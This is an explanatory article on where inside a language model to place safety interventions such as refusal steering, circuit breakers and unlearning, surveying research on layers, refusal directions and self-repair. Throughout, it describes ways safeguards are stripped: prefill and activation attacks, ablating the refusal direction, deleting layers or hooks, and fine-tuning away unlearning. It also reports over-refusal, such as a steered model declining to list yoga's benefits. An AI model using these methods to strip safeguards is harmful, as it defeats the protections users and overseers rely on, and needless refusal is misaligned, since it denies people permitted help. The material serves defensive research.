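# Where in a language model to place a safety intervention

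## What it means to choose a site in a language model

A safety intervention in a large language model changes the model's internal workings to make harmful output less likely, whereas a filter inspects the text that goes in or comes out. There are three main kinds of intervention. Some strengthen refusal, the model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Circuit breakers are trained changes that disrupt the model's processing once it begins to produce harmful content. Unlearning trains the model to lose chosen knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous.

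The site of a safety intervention is the part of the model it acts on, which can be one layer, a band of layers, a single position in the text or a set of weights. Even a small modern model has dozens of layers and billions of weights, so there are many possible sites. The choice affects how well the intervention works, what else it damages and who can undo it.

### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For example, *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning contest, used a model with seven billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

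Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, works on the current token alone. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that each part reads the token's vector and adds its result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention goes first, so the MLP reads a stream that already includes attention's contribution. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, converts it into one score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out this final conversion in full.

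A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed until someone trains or edits them.

A toy model shows the sum at work. It has two layers, a stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of two words. The first number in the final stream is the score for "Sure", the second is the score for "Sorry", and the third is working space. (The toy skips normalisation.) Suppose that a harmful request produces these values at the last token:

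| Step | Added to the stream | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Token enters | | (2, 0, 1) |
| Layer 1, attention | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Layer 1, MLP | (−1, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Layer 2, attention | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 3) |
| Layer 2, MLP | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 3, 2) |

"Sorry" scores 3 and "Sure" scores 2, which gives "Sorry" a probability of about 73%. A developer who wants firmer refusals might add (0, 4, 0) to the stream after layer 1, making it (1, 5, 3). Adding a vector to activations like this is called steering. If layer 2 then adds the same vector as before, the final stream is (2, 7, 2), and "Sorry" has a probability of 99%.

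But layer 2 reads the altered stream, so its own contribution may well change. Suppose its attention now adds (0, −1, 0) instead of (0, 2, 0). The model then ends at (2, 4, 2), and "Sorry" gets 88%. Only one of the four units the developer added is left. Real networks compensate for changes in roughly this way, which is called self-repair.

Layers differ in how much they add to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers' contributions relative to the size of the stream drop sharply near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. A layer number therefore gives little information on its own. For example, layer 20 is past the middle of a 32-layer model but in the first third of an 80-layer one.

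### Three choices behind one layer number

Choosing a site in a language model involves three separate choices: where to measure a signal, where to change activations while the model runs, and which weights to update in training. Descriptions of safety methods often name a single layer, and readers can easily misread what happens there.

Runtime methods involve the first two choices. In conditional activation steering, described in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the system checks the prompt against a condition at one layer. If the condition holds, it adds a refusal vector at other layers for every token of the reply, without changing the model's weights. J-Anchor, a defence from November 2026, also leaves the weights unchanged but separates the two choices further. It reads three layers to decide whether a request looks risky, then restores weakened refusal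 signals across the layers between 40% and 85% of the model's depth, or roughly layers 13 to 27 in a 32-layer model (Yang, Zhao and Li, *J-Anchor*, 2026).

Training methods measure too, but for another purpose. The target layer is the one at which the training loss measures or redirects activations. The updated layers are those whose weights the training changes. Two cases show the gap:

- Representation rerouting, a way of training circuit breakers, measures its loss at layers 10 and 20 but updates layers 0 to 20, in the setup of Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.
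- RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, measures at layer 7 and updates layers 5 to 7, in the comparison runs of *REVS* (2024).

RMU doesn't update layers after its target layer because their weights can't affect the loss. A loss measured on the activations at layer 7, for example, depends only on the weights of layer 7 and the layers before it, so training has no reason to adjust layer 8. How far back the updates reach is a free choice. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tuned RMU's target layer, its updated layers and the subset of weights within them independently. RMU is therefore a single-layer method only in the sense that it has one target layer, since it usually updates three.

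A site includes a token position as well as a layer, so the layer number alone doesn't fully specify it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) searched for the best vector for steering refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the best vector came from layer 15, at the last token before the reply. In Llama 3.2 3B it came from layer 12, four tokens from the end, and in Qwen 3 8B from layer 20, eight tokens from the end.

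### Interventions on activations and on weights

A single-layer intervention changes activations at one layer while the model runs, and a multi-layer intervention changes them at several. Both usually rely on a runtime hook, a piece of code that pauses the computation at a given layer to alter the activations there. A weight-level intervention changes the weights themselves, so the model needs no extra code when it runs.

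Steering and retraining can produce the same activations. In the toy model, the developer could retrain the MLP of layer 1 so that on harmful requests it adds (−1, 4, 2) instead of (−1, 0, 2). The stream after layer 1 would then be (1, 5, 3), as it is with steering. Unlike steering, retraining stores the change in the model file. It is also harder to get right, since the MLP has to learn to add the extra four units on harmful requests without changing what it adds on harmless ones.

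One practical reason to edit the weights is to save computation. A hook runs on every generation for as long as the model is in service, whereas a developer makes a weight edit only once. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this argument in *C-ΔΘ* for an edit that changes under 5% of a model's parameters and ships as an ordinary checkpoint, a saved set of weights that standard software can load.

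Many weight-level methods use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Training leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. A square matrix for a stream of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries, while the two matrices of a rank-8 LoRA adapter have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. The developer can keep the adapter in a separate file or merge it permanently into W. Zou and colleagues chose LoRA for rerouting because it made training more stable and preserved the model's other behaviour better than adjusting the weights directly.

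### Who can take the intervention out

How much protection a site gives depends on the attacker. Attackers are best ranked by what they can access, from the wording of a prompt to the model's weights.

| The attacker controls | What that allows | Interventions the attacker can simply remove |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Rewording a request until it slips through | None |
| The start of the reply | Forcing the model to continue from a compliant opening | None, though a safeguard that acts only on the first words of a reply no longer matters |
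| Input embeddings | Feeding in vectors that match no real token | None inside the network; filters that read the prompt's text lose their grip |
| Activations | Adding or subtracting vectors at any layer | Single-layer and multi-layer steering, by subtracting what the hook adds |
| Weights | Running the model on one's own machine, fine-tuning it, editing it | Every runtime hook, and any adapter in a separate file |

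The second kind of access matters more than it may seem, because refusal tends to depend on the first few words of the reply. An attacker who fills in those words (a prefill attack) gets past the point at which the model would have declined. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had ordinary refusal training and no circuit breakers. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Plain requests succeeded 12.4% of the time, and prompts with an optimised suffix 44.5%. Prefilling reached 84.9%, optimised input embeddings 80.4% and manipulated activations 91.2%. Prefilling beat the embedding attack despite needing less access. More access gives an attacker more options, but any one attack may still use them badly.

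Prefilling takes no skill on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and in 2024 some commercial services offered it as a feature. Attacks on embeddings and activations are rarer outside the laboratory, because a person who can write to a model's activations usually runs the model and so has the weights too. Zou and colleagues themselves call the embedding attack unrealistically strong. Still, there is decent evidence that such attacks are worth testing on a model that stays on its developer's servers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that the success of attacks on activations and weights correlates with that of prompt attacks that were new to the defences, and that fine-tuning attacks generally did better than the best prompt attacks. A developer can't list every future prompt,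 but tampering gives a rough, pessimistic estimate of what those prompts might achieve.

Runtime interventions offer no defence against someone who has the model's weights. A hook is code that the developer runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. This applies to J-Anchor and conditional steering, however well they perform on a server, and to separate guard models that screen inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deleting protective code among the ways to strip an open model of its safeguards, along with fine-tuning it for harmful use and undoing its safety training. A provider who serves the model through an API, an interface that passes requests to the provider's own machines, keeps both weights and hooks out of attackers' reach. Attackers can still try prompts, as *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence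 Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) points out.

A weight-level intervention at least stays in the model when it is distributed, so an attacker has to work to remove it. So far, this has taken little work. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. When the unmodified original is public, as it is for Llama-3 and most other models in this research, the attacker can more easily download that instead. Developers of open-weight models could at least report how well their safeguards withstand tampering, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed their documentation and found such reports generally absent.

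### Three measures that belong together

Most of this literature uses attack success rate as its main measure, but comparing rates requires knowing which attack was used and what counted as success. Yang and colleagues obtained harmful answers from an undefended Llama-3.1-8B on 1.9% of one set of requests when they simply asked, and on 65.2% when they also wrote the opening of the reply. Some studies count every reply that is not a refusal as a success, while others use a classifier to detect harmful content. Circuit breakers often turn a reply into gibberish, which counts as a successful attack under the first method but not the second.

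Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Test sets for it contain innocent questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Gibberish replies can distort this measure too, because a keyword search for apologies misses them. Zou and colleagues therefore also checked how improbable each reply's text was. Capability loss is the drop in the model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics or conversation.

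A model can get a perfect score on the first measure, an attack success rate of zero, by refusing everything or by losing the ability to form a sentence. Less extreme versions of both failures occur in real experiments. Yang and colleagues altered J-Anchor one part at a time on the model Qwen3.5-4B, under an attack that forces the first 500 tokens of the reply. On one set of harmful requests, attack success was 0.0% for the full defence, 0.3% without the gate that switches the defence on only for risky requests, and 0.3% when every request got the same fixed dose of refusal. The three versions are about equally good by this measure, but each alteration did damage that showed up mainly on one other measure. Removing the gate cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 87% to 43%, while over-refusal rose only from 6.4% to 8.8%. The fixed dose left mathematics accuracy at 87% but raised over-refusal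 to 42%.

Unlearning has a similar problem. It is usually measured by accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, where guessing gives 25%. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against their attacks, using a model that originally scored 70%. After the most effective tampering, seven of the eight were back at 57% or more. The eighth, TAR, stayed at 36%, but it often struggled to write fluently and scored only 0.12 for conversation, against 0.78 for the original model, so its low accuracy is not clear evidence of tamper resistance.

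Comparing sites fairly requires holding one measure fixed and comparing the others. Kasliwal and colleagues tuned each method to refuse a similar share of harmful requests, so that none could score better just by refusing more. On requests about crime to Gemma-3-4B, runtime steering refused 90.2% of the harmful ones and their weight edit refused 90.8%. Steering also refused 68.0% of harmless requests, while the weight edit refused 2.8%.

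## Finding the layers that matter for refusal

A developer who wants firmer refusals needs a shortlist of layers, because building and testing an intervention at every layer of a large model would take too long. Researchers usually look for layers where refusal shows in the activations, alter the activations there and see whether the replies change. Most of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model they found one direction in activation space that strongly influences whether the model refuses.

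### Difference in means

The method starts from two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each. They ran the model on every prompt and recorded the residual stream at each layer, at the few formatting tokens that sit between the user's request and the start of the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. For layer l and token position i, the refusal direction is

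r(l, i) = μ(l, i) − ν(l, i)

where μ is the average activation on the harmful prompts and ν the average on the harmless ones. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to a single prompt and keeps whatever separates the two sets.

In the toy model with a stream of three numbers, the stream might average (1, 4, 3) over harmful prompts at some layer and (1, 0, 0) over harmless ones. The refusal direction at that layer is then the difference, (0, 4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0, 0.8, 0.6).

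Each combination of layer and position produces its own vector, so a 32-layer model with five formatting tokens has 160 candidates. A layer sweep tries them one after another. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind. For each model, they kept the one vector that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause refusals when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

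*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still computes a difference in means at every layer and checks the direction by adding and removing it, but it compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mixes the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse. Comparing prompts by whether the model refused them captures the decision more closely, although the refused prompts are probably also more harmful on average.

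### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a direction tests whether refusal needs it. The operation, called ablation, measures how much of an activation x lies along the unit vector r̂ and subtracts that part:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

In the toy model, the stream (2, 3, 1) for one prompt has a component of 3 along the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6). Ablation removes that component and leaves (2, 0.6, −0.8). If the model now answers a request it used to refuse, refusal depended on something along that direction.

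Adding the direction (0, 4, 3) to the harmless average (1, 0, 0) gives the harmful average (1, 4, 3). If the model then refuses a harmless request, the direction is enough to cause refusal.

Arditi and colleagues found that models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply when the refusal direction was removed. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

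Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, it was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (its standing instructions) and 79.9% without it. The higher figure is the relevant one because an attacker who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt.

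Arditi and colleagues tested sufficiency by adding the vector only at the layer it came from, but they tested necessity by removing it at every layer and token position. Their result therefore shows that one direction is necessary across the whole network, but not that any single layer is necessary.

The best layer can also differ between ablation and steering. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran sweeps on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For ablation, they chose a direction from layer 12, at the marker that ends the user's turn. For steering, they used layer 16, three tokens later.

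The choice of prompts also matters. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar behaviour, including responses to requests that are harmful, lack needed information or assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. Adding any of them made the model refuse more harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. Ablation separated the directions better, since removing the one for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A sweep that uses only harmful prompts may therefore miss part of what makes a model decline.

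### Leaving out the best layer

A July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested whether the strongest layer is needed. It first removed each layer's own direction at that layer alone. Layer 12 turned the most refusals into compliance, which agrees with the earlier work on Llama 3. The replication then compared three broader ablations on 100 harmful prompts:

| Direction removed | Layers covered | Attack success | Refusal score |
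|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction | All 32 | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | All 32 | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction | All except layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The refusal score comes from the model's scores for its next token, and a lower score means the model is further from refusing. Layer 12 supplies an unusually good direction, because applying it at every layer moves the model much further from refusing than applying each layer's own direction. Yet skipping layer 12 changes the result by only one prompt in a hundred, which is within noise.

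This is weaker evidence than it seems that refusal doesn't depend on layer 12. What layer 12 adds to the residual stream is still there when layer 13 reads it. If neighbouring layers have similar refusal directions, which seems likely, an ablation at layer 13 also removes layer 12's contribution. The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to intervene at layer 12. Testing whether the model needs the computation inside layer 12 would require removing the layer's own output.

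The replication also covers only one model and used keywords to detect refusals. All three ablations reached the ceiling for attack success, so the comparison could not reveal a difference between them. The few replies still counted as refusals were compliant and merely contained words such as "illegal" or "cannot". Before any intervention, the same keyword list flagged 15 of 100 replies to harmless prompts, but none was a real refusal when read.

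### Deleting layers and deleting attention

Two other studies removed parts of the network itself, with results that seem to contradict each other. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, deleted whole layers and raised attack success from 0% to between 91.4% and 92.8% in three models. They concluded that safety mechanisms are highly localised. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no single attention head or layer whose removal selectively switched refusal off, and concluded that refusal is distributed and redundant. The experiments differ in almost every respect that matters:

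| | Zhao and colleagues | Kwon |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a smaller check on the 14B Phi-3-medium |
| Part removed | Runs of consecutive layers, attention and MLP together | One attention head, or all the attention in one layer |
| What counts as success | Any run of layers works for that prompt | The one component under test works |
| Check on the output | GPT-4o judged whether it was harmful | Kwon read the replies and compared them with those to harmless prompts |

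The rule for counting successes probably explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried deleting many different runs of layers on each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any deletion produced a harmful answer. Even if the runs were no longer than three layers, a 32-layer model has 93 of them. If each deletion worked on a given prompt only 3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the 93 would succeed on 94% of prompts. Real deletions are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a figure above 90% is possible even if no single run of layers is decisive.

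Chance can't explain the whole result, though, because the successful deletions cluster. In Llama-2-7B, layer 2 belonged to a successful run for about 76% of prompts. The share fell sharply over the next few layers and was close to zero beyond layer 13. Something in that model's early layers clearly matters for refusal.

Deleting an early layer could remove a mechanism that recognises harm, or damage the model's understanding of the prompt so badly that refusal fails along with much else. GPT-4o would presumably not have scored gibberish as harmful, so many of the replies must have been readable. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure coherence separately, and their deletion test used only harmful prompts. A better test would delete the same consecutive layers for every prompt, including harmless ones, and examine the replies.

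Kwon's experiment shows why reading the replies is important. Removing any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or all of the attention in layer 12, left refusal unchanged, even though both changes visibly altered the model's next-token scores. Removing the attention in the first layer reduced refusals to zero, but only because the replies were nonsense like "silly silly noble glorious". With all attention removed, the model gave the same nonsense whether the request was harmful or not.

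The check on Phi-3-medium showed the same pattern in milder form. Of its 40 layers, only the input layer made a clear difference. Removing that layer's attention lowered refusal from 100% to 69% on 16 prompts and made the replies more repetitive. Both studies therefore found the earliest layers fragile, and they differ mainly in how they interpret this.

Kwon's negative result also has a large gap, because it covers only attention. The MLPs hold a large share of a model's weights, and Zhao and colleagues deleted them along with the attention. A compact refusal mechanism in the MLPs would be consistent with both sets of results. Self-repair in later layers may also hide a part's role when only that part is removed.

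The two studies seem compatible. For most harmful prompts, deleting some stretch of early layers gets a harmful answer from the models Zhao and colleagues tested. That doesn't show that any one stretch controls refusal in general, and Kwon's result makes it unlikely that a single attention component does, at least in small models.

### Different work at different depths

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found signs that layers in the 42-layer model Gemma-2-9B do different jobs, whereas asking which layer matters assumes that they do the same job with different strength. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At layers 9, 20 and 31, they removed the 250 features most associated with harmful requests, then had another model rate the replies' compliance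 from 0 to 5.

Removing the harm features at layer 9 raised compliance with harmful requests by only 0.05, compared with 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. The two deeper layers differed mainly in their side effects. Khindkar and Povarova also asked the model about itself, including requests to reveal its system prompt, which it normally refuses. Removing the harm features at layer 20 barely affected those replies (0.05), but removing them at layer 31 raised compliance by 0.65.

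The leading features at layer 9 respond to procedural content such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 respond to apologies and safety warnings. This suggests that early layers represent the request's topic, middle layers distinguish between reasons for refusal, and late layers prepare the wording that different kinds of refusal share. If so, an intervention at layer 31 would affect refusals in general, whereas one at layer 20 could be more selective.

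Steering at layer 20 also disrupted the model least. Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction at layers 20, 25, 28 and 31, and the model stayed coherent at every strength they tried only at layer 20. At layer 31, a medium strength made every reply degenerate. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 of 26 was the best of the four layers they tested, again near the middle.

The evidence is thin, however. Each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect at layer 20 runs from 0.30 to 1.50, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.75 isn't meaningful. The study sampled only 3 of 42 layers, so it can't show where one role ends and the next begins.

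The layer 9 result is also in some tension with the layer deletions. Layer 9 of 42 is about as deep as layer 7 of 32, which lies inside the band from 2 to 12 that Zhao and colleagues identified as critical. The difference in method may explain this. Removing 250 features leaves the rest of a layer's computation in place, while deleting the layer also removes ordinary language processing that later layers need.

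Layer numbers from small models may not carry over to other models. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin found in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) that refusal is spread more widely across the layers of many newer models, especially very large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks.

### Reading from a layer and acting on it

A layer can be a good place to detect refusal without being a good place to change it. In Kwon's study, for example, a weak prefill, which forced the reply to open with a noncommittal phrase, left Qwen2.5-1.5B refusing 41 harmful prompts and complying with 29. The single direction that best separated the two groups was at layer 27, near the end of the network, and scored 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding that direction at layer 27 during a full-strength prefill attack restored no refusals at any dose.

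At layer 12, the difference between refused and answered prompts separated the groups about as well as a harm direction did, with scores of 0.648 and 0.640. Adding the refused-versus-answered direction restored refusal on at most 7% of prompts, while adding the harm direction restored it on 48%. A random direction of the same size restored it on 14%. Reading accuracy therefore did not predict which direction would restore refusal. The sample of 70 prompts is small, but the gap between 7% and 48% is large.

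Conversely, an intervention can work at a layer that refusal doesn't depend on. In Llama-2-7B, deleting layers from 19 onwards had a negligible effect on refusal. But when Zhao and colleagues instead pushed the activations in layers 22 to 28 towards those of harmless prompts, 54.8% of harmful requests succeeded. The same push in layers 2 to 8 reached 66.8%, not much higher. This makes sense if the model recognises harm mainly in its early layers and the residual stream carries the result forward. An intervention at a late layer could then overwrite that result, even if the layer itself adds little to it.

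Researchers who edit facts in language models faced the same problem earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" cut this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. The layers that restored the most probability appeared to hold the fact.

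If tracing finds the layers that store a fact, those should also be the best layers to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that rewrites a weight matrix in one MLP, to make the model give a new, false answer. They tried it at nine layers and compared its success with the tracing results for the same fact. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

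Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from one bad layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. In practice, many layers work about equally well for this kind of edit, including layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. On that task, tracing results did help predict success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing layers by their tracing results.

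Storing a fact is a narrower task than deciding whether to refuse, so these numbers don't transfer directly to safety interventions. The warning still applies, and Kwon's results at layers 12 and 27 support it. A developer can use a sweep to narrow down the layers, but should choose the final site by testing the intended intervention at each remaining layer.

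## How later layers undo or carry forward a change

The effect of an edit is hard to predict from its layer because it depends on every layer that comes after. Suppose a developer adds a vector Δ to the residual stream after layer 10. As in the two-layer toy model, Δ stays in the stream, but later layers read it and may write something different as a result. The change that reaches the end of the network is therefore

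Δ + (change in what layer 11 writes) + (change in what layer 12 writes) + …

Researchers call the effect of Δ alone the direct effect, and the effect of the whole sum the total effect. Later layers amplify the edit if they write more in the same direction, and cancel part of it if they write in the opposite direction.

Removing a signal can also fail because attention can retrieve the same information from other tokens, and other features at the same token may carry it too. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) shows a 10-layer model recovering information in this way, although after corrupted input rather than an internal edit. At the first layer, swapping activations at the corrupted tokens changed the output about 20 times as much as swapping them at clean tokens. By layers 3 and 4, swaps at the clean tokens had the larger effect.

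A layer can partly cancel the previous layer's output even when nobody has edited the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the pattern was clearest in the first two-thirds of the network. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

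The next layer's response to a change depends on the change's direction. Along the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution, the response per unit clustered around −1 and +0.5. At −1, the next layer subtracts one unit for every unit in its input, so it cancels an addition of three units. At +0.5, it adds half a unit for every unit, so three units become 4.5. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged, but they didn't test this or measure the response along the refusal direction.

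### A toy calculation

Suppose a model refuses if the final stream has at least 2 units along the refusal direction, and a certain harmful request produces none. A developer can add 3 units. Later layers cancel half of what the developer adds early, a quarter of what they add in the middle, and none of what they add near the end.

| Where the developer adds | Added | Written back | Left at the end | Does the model refuse? |
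|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Late | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Early, middle and late | 1 + 1 + 1 | −0.5 − 0.25 − 0 | 2.25 | Yes |

The late addition looks best here only because the toy model leaves out how later layers use a refusal signal. In a real model, those layers may need the signal to build a coherent refusal, and a late addition leaves few layers to use it. That would fit the degenerate replies that Khindkar and Povarova got when they steered Gemma-2-9B at a late layer. An early addition may also lie along a direction that later layers amplify.

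Spreading the addition out helps in the toy example only because part of it is added late. Three early additions of 1 would each lose half, leaving 1.5 in total, the same as a single early addition of 3. The developer could also add 4 units early, which would leave 2.

The reasoning so far assumes that later layers cancel a fixed share of any change. If they can cancel only up to a certain amount, one large change survives better than several small ones. If they respond only to large changes, several small ones survive better. How cancellation varies with the size of the change matters as much as how much is cancelled overall, and most of the evidence on this comes from removing signals rather than adding them.

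### Backup heads

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of "Anna" to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that removing all three shrank the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 5%. Other heads, now called backup name movers, compensated for most of the loss.

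*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal with a different kind of ablation, which reduced the margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. When the eight known backup heads were removed as well, the total damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each of these heads alone.

Backups are hard to find in an intact model because they do little there. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's importance twice, with the name movers present and with them gone, and ranked the heads by how much their importance grew. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.67. A layer sweep for refusal looks only at the intact model too, so it could miss backup routes in the same way. (Some training methods try to create such spare routes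 for refusal on purpose.)

### Anti-erasure

Some of the recovery in GPT-2 small came from heads that suppressed the answer less than before. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in layer 10 that lowers the score of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the head makes a second "love" less likely. In the name task, this head and a similar one in layer 11 lower the score of the name that the name movers promote. When the name movers are removed, that name is predicted less strongly, so the two heads suppress it less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

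In anti-erasure, removing a component also stops a later component from counteracting it. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. No other component has taken over its function, although the network appears to have repaired 0.7 of the damage.

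### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 32-layer Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured how the replacement changed each later layer's contribution to the score of the model's top answer.

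In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. This is called the Hydra effect. When a middle layer was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. The size of the removed contribution was most closely related to the later layers' response at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variation.

However, much of the response was anti-erasure, meaning that late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer in this model, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. At layer 23, these MLPs supplied almost all of the response, so the closest match in the study involved hardly any new heads.

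The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. This rules out an earlier theory that dropout is the general cause of self-repair.

### Single heads, normalisation and noise

The Chinchilla study covered one kind of prompt and removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as

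self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mainly in later layers. It was usually partial, and it varied so much from token to token that removing an attention head sometimes improved the prediction. A developer therefore can't assume that later layers will undo 70%, or any other average share, of every edit.

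Part of the repair needed no response from later heads or MLPs at all. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. (This step is LayerNorm, or a close relative of it.) Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, which lowers S to S′ and scales up everything that is left:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

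Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale has offset 0.19 of the head's 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They consider this a rough guide, since they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Steering probably has the opposite problem, because a large added vector lengthens the stream and the division then shrinks everything else in it.

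Anti-erasure appeared here too, in small groups of neurons. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the compensating neurons changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a developer couldn't prevent the repair by editing a short fixed list of neurons.

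### Dormant refusal features

None of these experiments involved refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for self-repair in refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, in their AAAI-26 paper *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they used sparse autoencoders to search for a set of features whose removal made the model comply. They found such a set for 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

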